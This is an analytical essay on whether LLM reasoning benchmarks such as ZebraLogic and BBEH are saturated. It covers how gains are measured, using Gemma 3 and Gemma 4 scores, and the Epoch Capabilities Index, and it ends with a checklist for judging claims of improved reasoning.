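Whether ZebraLogic is now saturated depends on the formula. Its top three scores are 97.3%, 95.5% and 95.0%. Akhtar and colleagues' index for these scores is 0.80, which counts as high saturation, but it is below 0.01 when calculated with the ordinary standard error. The first model's lead over the second is about two standard errors, so it is probably more than luck in the choice of puzzles, though the developers may have used different prompts or output limits. The gap between second and third is negligible. LLM Stats lists eight models with an average of 90.3%, so the five below the top three average about 87%. The benchmark can still separate these five from the leaders, but it has little room left to measure improvement on the top scores.

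### Whether larger grids restore the difficulty

A puzzle generator can always produce harder puzzles by using larger grids or, as in ZebraLogic-Hard, less helpful clues. *MultiZebraLogic* chose puzzle sizes to suit the model being tested. Puzzles with two houses and three attributes were hard enough for GPT-4o mini, which solved 36% of them, while puzzles for o3-mini had to have four houses and five attributes.

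Skaisgiris and colleagues built ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 bigger puzzles whose largest grids allow about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Their best system solved 84.75% of the set, but it relied on a solver, so the result doesn't show how a leading model would do alone. Larger grids would probably lower a leading model's score, since accuracy fell with size for every model Lin and colleagues tested. But larger grids would demand more of the same kind of deduction, so they would restore the spread between models without making the test broader.

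Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argues that making benchmarks harder only postpones saturation. Hu rescored eight benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, and found that much of the saturation came from scoring each attempt only as a pass or a fail. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass/fail scoring leaves out. Hu recommends graded credit instead.

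Researchers could do something similar for logic grids by reporting the largest grid a model solves half the time, or how many tokens it uses per solved puzzle. Two models that both score 97% might differ greatly on either measure. Neither measure would show whether a model's skill extends beyond logic grids.

### Where BBEH stands

The highest published BBEH score still appears to be 74.4%, from Gemma 4 31B. LLM Stats lists nine models, and the second and third are also Gemma 4 models, with 64.8% and 33.1%. No one seems to have published exact scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

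*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of how slightly older models score on BBEH. It introduced a new reasoning benchmark and ran several models on BBH and BBEH for comparison. Every model scored substantially lower on General365 than on the other two. Gemini 3 Pro, which was apparently among the models tested, scored 62.8% on General365, so its BBEH score must be well above that. o3-mini also scored lower on General365 (44.4%) than in Kazemi and colleagues' original BBEH results (54.2%).

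Liu and colleagues describe BBEH inconsistently, calling the existing benchmarks "almost saturated" in one place and saying in another that BBEH still presents substantial challenges. If a model with 31 billion parameters scores 74.4%, the strongest models probably score higher, but any estimate of how much higher would be a guess.

Most reports on new models omit BBEH, but readers can't tell why from the omission alone. Developers dropped BBH because nearly every leading model did well on it. They might also leave out a benchmark because their model did badly, a rival did better, or customers now care more about coding and office work than puzzles.

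BBEH, unlike BBH, also never became a standard test. Akhtar and colleagues selected 60 benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports up to November 2025, and included BBH but not BBEH or ZebraLogic. BBEH's absence from later reports is therefore much weaker evidence of saturation than the disappearance of a benchmark that everyone used to report. Anyone with access to a model can settle whether BBEH is saturated by running its 4,520 public questions.

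### Ceilings below 100%

Even a perfect reasoner will score below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, it should score about 97%. Ambiguous questions also lower its expected score. If 40 questions in a test of 1,000 each have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect reasoner that picks at random will lose about 20 marks, give or take three.

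Near the ceiling, errors in the answer key can reverse a ranking. If 30 of the official answers on a 1,000-question test are wrong, a model A that answers every question correctly scores 97.0%. Suppose model B gets 15 of the other 970 questions wrong but gives the official wrong answer to 20 of the 30, perhaps because it saw them in training. It scores 97.5% and ranks above model A. A score above the ceiling is therefore suspicious, because a model can reach it only by matching wrong official answers.

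On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Hu found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the error introduced by faulty tests. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

A solver checked ZebraLogic's puzzles, so the highest achievable score should be very close to 100%. The leading model's 27 failures are probably real, meaning that it either didn't solve the puzzle or didn't give a complete, readable answer.

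BBEH is more mixed because its tasks on sarcasm, humour, causal judgement and ambiguous pronouns could have much lower ceilings than its code-generated tasks. If a perfect reasoner could reach only 75% on those four tasks and 100% on the other 19, its average would be about 96%. A score of 74.4% would then still leave plenty of room for improvement, though a model scoring 75% on the sarcasm task might already have reached the ceiling for that task.

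### General365 and the next replacement

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually build a harder one. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes this cycle to better models and the likely presence of test questions in training data, and asks whether passing such tests demonstrates reasoning. General365, from a team mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, is a recent example of a harder benchmark built in this cycle.

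Liu and colleagues mainly criticize BBH and BBEH for repetition. They paired questions with those closest in meaning and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the reasoning was, from 0 for unrelated to 5 for nearly identical. The average was 4.71 for BBH and 4.80 for BBEH, compared with 2.16 for General365.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. BBEH has up to 200 questions per task, so a question's nearest neighbour will nearly always come from the same task. General365 has three variants of each of its 365 original problems, but Liu and colleagues say they checked diversity on the originals. Including the variants would have raised its average similarity. Still, the complaint is sound, because a developer can practise on all 23 of BBEH's kinds of task, which would be much harder with 365 separately written problems.

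The problems need only school-level knowledge and fall into eight overlapping categories, including complex constraints, spatial and temporal reasoning, finding the best strategy, and "semantic interference", in which the rules contradict common sense or the wording misleads. People wrote the original problems, and a language model drafted variants, which experts then reviewed. The team removed problems that top models solved easily, which creates the same bias against the models available at the time as BBEH's selection method.

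One published example looks like a logic grid puzzle. Five strangers, A to E, stand in order of age, with the youngest on the left. Fifteen clues describe their ages, clothes, shoes and home regions, and the solver must multiply together all the ages that C might have. The solution runs as follows:

1. One person is 35, which is 16 less than the other four ages combined, so those four add up to 51. Two of the four are 12, which leaves 27 for the other two.
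2. D is five years older than B. That allows three sets of ages: 7, 12, 12, 20 and 35; 11, 12, 12, 16 and 35; or 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35.
3. In the first two sets, B is the youngest and stands at the left end. A stands next to B, so A would be second from the left. But the person there comes from South Africa, and A comes from Morocco.
4. That leaves the third set, in which D is 17 and stands fourth. C stands next to D and so is either third, aged 12, or fifth, aged 35. The answer is 12 × 35 = 420.

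Unlike a ZebraLogic puzzle, this one leaves the arrangement open, mixes arithmetic with deduction and includes many unnecessary details. A model trained on logic grids would have some relevant practice but couldn't follow a familiar routine from start to finish.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | General365 | Complex constraints | Semantic interference |
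|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.8% | 65.3% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.8% | 62.9% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5 Thinking | 59.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 58.6% | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking (2509) | 44.4% | 48.5% | 44.7% |
| o3-mini | 44.4% | 47.4% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.1% |

Stronger models have come out since, so 62.8% no longer indicates the best that models can do. The scores also show how little the saturation index depends on difficulty. The top five models scored between 58.2% and 62.8%, which gives General365 an index of 0.84 by Akhtar and colleagues' method. It was therefore highly "saturated" when it was released, even though the best model typically missed more than a third of the questions.

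### Whether each successor measures the same ability

BBH, BBEH and General365 are all presented as tests of general reasoning, but they cover different skills. BBEH kept BBH's humour, sarcasm and sports knowledge. General365 limits the knowledge required, has no category for humour or sarcasm, and adds strategy and probability. A model could improve greatly on one of these benchmarks without improving on another, and both results could be correct.

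The same models compare differently on logic grids and General365. LongCat-Flash-Thinking beat o3-mini (high) on ZebraLogic by 95.5% to 91.7%. On General365, what appears to be the same version tied with o3-mini overall and led by only about a point on complex constraints, the category closest to logic grids. The low General365 scores prove little by themselves, because Liu and colleagues selected hard problems. But the ZebraLogic lead did not carry over, as one would expect if it came partly from training on logic grids.

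Image recognition offers a more optimistic precedent. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy usually changes from one dataset to another, but rankings carry over surprisingly well. On this view, a successor benchmark can preserve the older test's rankings even if its scores are much lower.

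That argument is weaker for language models. The ImageNot experiment compared designs that had all been trained on the same new data. Language models tested on a new benchmark may differ in how much their developers have already trained them on similar tasks.

Exam boards face the same difficulty when they replace an exam, and they often repeat some old questions in the new one to put both on a common scale. General365 instead removed problems that closely resembled those in existing benchmarks. This makes it a better test of unfamiliar problems, but its scores can't be read as a continuation of BBEH's.

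## How the choice of benchmark changes the measured improvement

How much a model seems to have improved can depend on the benchmark. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 31B, an open model slightly larger than its March 2025 predecessor, Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind's model card compares the two on a dozen benchmarks. Gemma 4 did better on all of them, but the improvement looks modest on some and very large on others.

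### Four ways to express a gain

If a model's accuracy rises from a to b, both written as fractions, there are at least four ways to express the gain:

- The gain in points is b − a.
- The ratio of the scores is b/a.
- The share of errors removed is (b − a)/(1 − a).
- The gain in log-odds is log[b/(1 − b)] − log[a/(1 − a)], using natural logarithms. The odds, b/(1 − b), are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

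On BBEH, Gemma 3 scored 19.3% and Gemma 4 scored 74.4%. That is a gain of 55.1 points, 3.9 times as many right answers, or 68% fewer wrong ones. The odds of a right answer rose from 0.24 to 2.91, a gain of 2.50 in log-odds.

The table applies all four measures to six benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The IFEval and Terminal-Bench Hard scores come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

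| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Points | Ratio | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 20.8% | 89.2% | +68.4 | 4.3 | 86% | +3.45 |
| BBEH | 19.3% | 74.4% | +55.1 | 3.9 | 68% | +2.50 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 84.3% | +41.9 | 2.0 | 73% | +1.99 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.0% | 36.0% | +32.0 | 9.0 | 33% | +2.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6% | 85.2% | +17.6 | 1.3 | 54% | +1.01 |
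| IFEval | 90.4% | 98.9% | +8.5 | 1.1 | 89% | +2.26 |

Gemma removed the largest share of its errors on IFEval, although its gain in points was smallest there. Terminal-Bench Hard shows the largest ratio but the smallest share of errors removed. BBEH ranks second in points gained and fourth in share of errors removed, behind GPQA Diamond, so whether Gemma improved more on BBEH than on GPQA Diamond depends on the measure.

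The best measure depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who must find and fix every wrong answer will care most about the share of errors removed. Ratios are sensitive to small differences when the first score is low. If Gemma 3 had scored 2% on Terminal-Bench Hard instead of 4%, the ratio would have doubled to 18, while the gain would have grown by only two percentage points.

Guessing also distorts the ratio. Correcting the BBEH scores for the 8.4% expected from guessing lowers them to 11.9% and 72.1% and raises their ratio from 3.9 to 6.1. The share of errors removed stays at 68% because the correction multiplies both error rates by the same factor.

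Log-odds treat right and wrong answers symmetrically and leave room for improvement near 100%, but they are noisy when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. AIME has only 30 questions, so the standard error of its log-odds gain is roughly 0.7. Its gain is 0.95 larger than BBEH's, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Gemma 4 scored 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 26.5% with a search tool. The model card gives no Gemma 3 score for this exam, so it can't be used to calculate a gain. Gemma 4 looks weak on this exam alone but nearly perfect on IFEval.

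### The older model ran without thinking

The card marks Gemma 3's results "no think", while Gemma 4 ran in thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The comparison therefore combines the effects of a newer model and longer reasoning.

Longer reasoning could account for much of the gain, especially in mathematics. Kazemi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o scored 13.4% on the 2024 AIME and o3-mini (high) scored 87.3%, a gap similar to the one between the two Gemma models. On BBEH, the two OpenAI models scored 22.3% and 54.2%. They differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of its effect.

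The handicap may have differed between benchmarks. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPQA Diamond but not for BBEH. The identical BBEH score suggests that the card reuses those results. If it does, Gemma 3 was prompted more explicitly to write out its reasoning on GPQA Diamond than on BBEH.

Users can switch off Gemma 4's thinking mode, so running BBEH once without it would show how much the mode contributes, but the model card includes no such run. The combined gain is still the relevant one for someone who will use Gemma 4 with thinking on, though the longer answers take more time and computation.

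### Which BBEH scores to compare

Google's card lists a score of 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B, but Google doesn't specify which of BBEH's two averages it uses. In Kazemi and colleagues' results, the model has an adjusted harmonic mean of 4.9% and a micro average of 18.8%. The plain average of its 23 task scores in those results is 19.3%, the same as Google's figure.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* labels its BBEH scores "micro avg", but its score for Gemma 3 27B differs from the micro average by half a point, probably because of a mistake or a separate run. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* scores for Gemma 2 27B and two smaller Gemma 3 models exactly match Kazemi and colleagues' micro averages. None of the scores in either report is close to the corresponding harmonic mean.

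Gemma 4's 74.4% should therefore be compared with o3-mini (high)'s 54.2%, which gives Gemma 4 a lead of 20 points. Comparing it with o3-mini (high)'s harmonic mean of 44.8% would wrongly increase the lead to 30 points, and comparing it with Gemma 3's harmonic mean would wrongly suggest a fifteenfold improvement.

Gemma 4's harmonic mean could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 75%, depending on how evenly its correct answers are spread across the tasks. The low end is very unlikely, but it is consistent with the published score.

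### How difficulty determines when progress shows

The smaller Gemma 4 models allow a cleaner comparison because they all ran in thinking mode. The smallest, E2B and E4B, have 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters.

| Benchmark | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 89.2% |
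| BBEH | 21.9% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 74.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 5.2% | 19.5% |

Which step up in model size brought the biggest improvement depends on the benchmark. Between E4B and 12B, the AIME score rose by 35 points and the BBEH score by 20. Between 12B and 31B, AIME rose by only 12 points, while BBEH rose by 21. In that last step, GPQA Diamond rose by 5.5 points, but the score on Humanity's Last Exam nearly quadrupled.

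This is what we would expect if each benchmark responds to ability along an S-shaped curve. Weak models fail almost every question, so the curve starts out flat. It becomes steep where models can solve some questions but not others, then flattens again when few questions remain. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group calculates its capabilities index, gives the curve this formula:

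expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. The formula gives these expected scores as capability rises in equal steps:

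| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16% | 1% |
| 135 | 30% | 10% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

Steady progress looks like a breakthrough on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI score rises by 9, 38, 40 and then 10 points, while the WeirdML score rises by 14 to 19 points each time. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might conclude that models had suddenly learned to reason and then stopped improving.

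New reasoning benchmarks are especially likely to show this pattern because their builders choose questions that current models fail. Models therefore start near the bottom of the curve, with the steep part still ahead. BBEH's builders selected tasks this way, so large gains in the following years were likely even without an unusual change in the rate of progress.

All-or-nothing marking can make scores rise more steeply. On 50-step problems, increasing a model's accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises its score from about 8% to about 60%, so a small improvement in reliability can look like a new ability.

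Some jumps in scores reflect real jumps in ability, and the arrival of reasoning models probably caused one. When ability jumps, scores should rise faster than usual on many benchmarks at once, including those where scores usually rise slowly as ability increases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, proposes using a common scale to detect such accelerations.

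If the formula holds, a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal α(C − D), so an improvement in capability raises them by α times the improvement, regardless of the benchmark's difficulty. Gemma's log-odds rose by 3.45 on AIME and 1.01 on MMLU-Pro, which could mean that the model improved more at mathematics or that AIME has a steeper slope (a larger α).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses these curves to put models on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. A statistical model uses only the scores to estimate each AI model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

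It links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old and a newer benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the newer one. Its log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the newer benchmark is about 28 points harder (2.77/0.1). Model Z has never been tested on the old benchmark but scores 50% on the newer one. Its capability is therefore about 14 points above X's, and it should score about 94% on the old benchmark.

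These links allow comparisons between models released years apart, even if every benchmark the older models were tested on has since saturated. They also carry errors from one benchmark to another. If X had been trained on the old benchmark's questions, the newer benchmark would look harder than it is, and Z's lead over models tested only on the old one would look too large. Using many models to link each pair of benchmarks reduces this problem.

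Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

How large that five-point improvement looks depends on the measure. On the curves above, it would raise the expected ARC-AGI score by less than half a percentage point, from 99.3% to 99.8%, and the WeirdML score by about four points, from 87% to 91%. But when the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship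 still holds, a tiny gain on ARC-AGI could accompany a large practical improvement.

A record score also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### What a single scale hides

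Two models can have the same ECI but be good at different things. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which reveal some of these differences. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score, and that models whose developers optimise for benchmarks may get scores that are too high. It sees some evidence that this happens more with open models, which include Gemma.

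A single scale also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, adds human test-takers and finds that this assumption fails, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. Humanity's First Exam is built around such questions. The post replaces the single capability with four separate skills.

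Even the distances between scores on the ECI are open to question. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. This objection seems right, though the scale isn't wholly arbitrary, since one set of capability scores has to fit dozens of benchmarks at once. A differently shaped curve might fit about as well but change the distances. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

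Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the largest component. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, much like the general factor in other studies.

The next component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave high positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or acts as an office worker, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the title.

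Epoch considers two explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Either would produce one large component. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

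This evidence is slight because models from one developer share data and methods, so the ten models at the extremes amount to little more than two independent cases. Epoch also filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could exaggerate resemblances within a model family. As Epoch suggests, a better test would be to check whether the main dimension predicts scores on an unusual task that developers have not trained for, though outsiders rarely know which tasks those are.

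### "The Benchmark Lottery"

In an early general statement of the problem, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed that choosing different tasks could substantially change how machine-learning methods ranked against one another, in fields including language processing and computer vision. A method might therefore look superior because of the tasks its research community happened to adopt. They also argued that every benchmark implies a view about what is important, which can steer research towards some abilities and away from others.

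The uneven gains from GPT-4o to o3-mini (high) on BBEH show how large the effect can be for language models. These two selections each contain four of the 23 tasks:

| Tasks | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting, Temporal Sequences, Buggy Tables, Multistep Arithmetic | 3.1% | 72.8% |
| Causal Understanding, Disambiguation QA, NYCC, SARC Triples | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| All 23 tasks (micro average) | 22.3% | 54.2% |

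o3-mini leads by 70 points on the first set, while GPT-4o leads on the second by a margin small enough to be luck. Choosing tasks after seeing the results produces extreme examples, but a benchmark builder interested only in formal problems could have chosen the first set in good faith, and one interested in everyday language could have chosen the second.

Rankings across whole benchmarks agree more often than this example might suggest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will rank a pair of models in opposite orders in nearly a quarter of cases. Most of those pairs will be models of similar ability, which are often the ones a buyer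 is choosing between. Some of the correlations may also be based on as few as five models.

Scores on a composite index also depend on which benchmarks its makers choose. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gives Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 on its index, up from 10 for Gemma 3 27B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scores 42, and Artificial Analysis attributes its lead over Gemma 4 mainly to tasks in which models act as agents. The two models tied on GPQA Diamond, and Gemma 4 led by three points on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. An index that gave less weight to agent tasks could put Gemma 4 first.

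Developers can also choose which results to display. The table on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page leaves out BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. It includes the retail part of τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where the score rose from 6.6% to 86.4%. The model card gives the average of all three parts, which rose from 16.2% to 76.9%. The airline score rose from 39.0% to 75.0%. All the figures are correct, but the gain on the retail part is more than twice the gain on the airline part.

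The same page gives ratings from Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Gemma's rating rose from 1365 to 1452. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. That is a much smaller change than the AIME scores suggest, partly because many everyday requests don't require difficult reasoning and the older model could already handle them.

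### How to read a claimed gain in reasoning

A reader can check a claim that a model "reasons better" in the following order:

1. Find out exactly what the score is, including the version of the benchmark, the number of questions and the type of average.
2. Compare the test conditions, such as thinking mode, tools, output limits and number of attempts. If they differ, look for a run of the newer model under the older conditions.
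3. Calculate the share of errors removed and the gain in log-odds as well as the gain in points. If they rank the benchmarks differently, don't claim that the model improved most on any one of them.
4. Check where the scores lie on the curve. If either is below 10% or above 90%, look for an easier or harder benchmark that separates the models better.
5. Compare the gain with the sampling error and with any likely errors in the answer key.
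6. Look at the scores for individual tasks, and limit the claim to the kinds of task that improved.
7. Look for missing results, especially on benchmarks that the developer reported for its previous model.
8. Find out what the developer trained the model on, then look for a similar gain on a test with a different structure and format.

Gemma 4's BBEH gain passes several of these checks. The scores use nearly the same average, both lie between 10% and 90%, and the 55-point difference on 4,520 questions is far larger than the sampling error. The gain does less well on the other checks, since the models ran under different conditions and Google has not published Gemma 4's scores on the 23 tasks. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the developers filtered benchmark material out of the pre-training data, but it doesn't explain how or mention such a filter for later training. The evidence supports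 the claim that Gemma 4 with thinking answers far more BBEH questions than Gemma 3 did without it. To find out which kinds of reasoning improved, someone would have to run the benchmark with thinking on and off and publish the score for each task.
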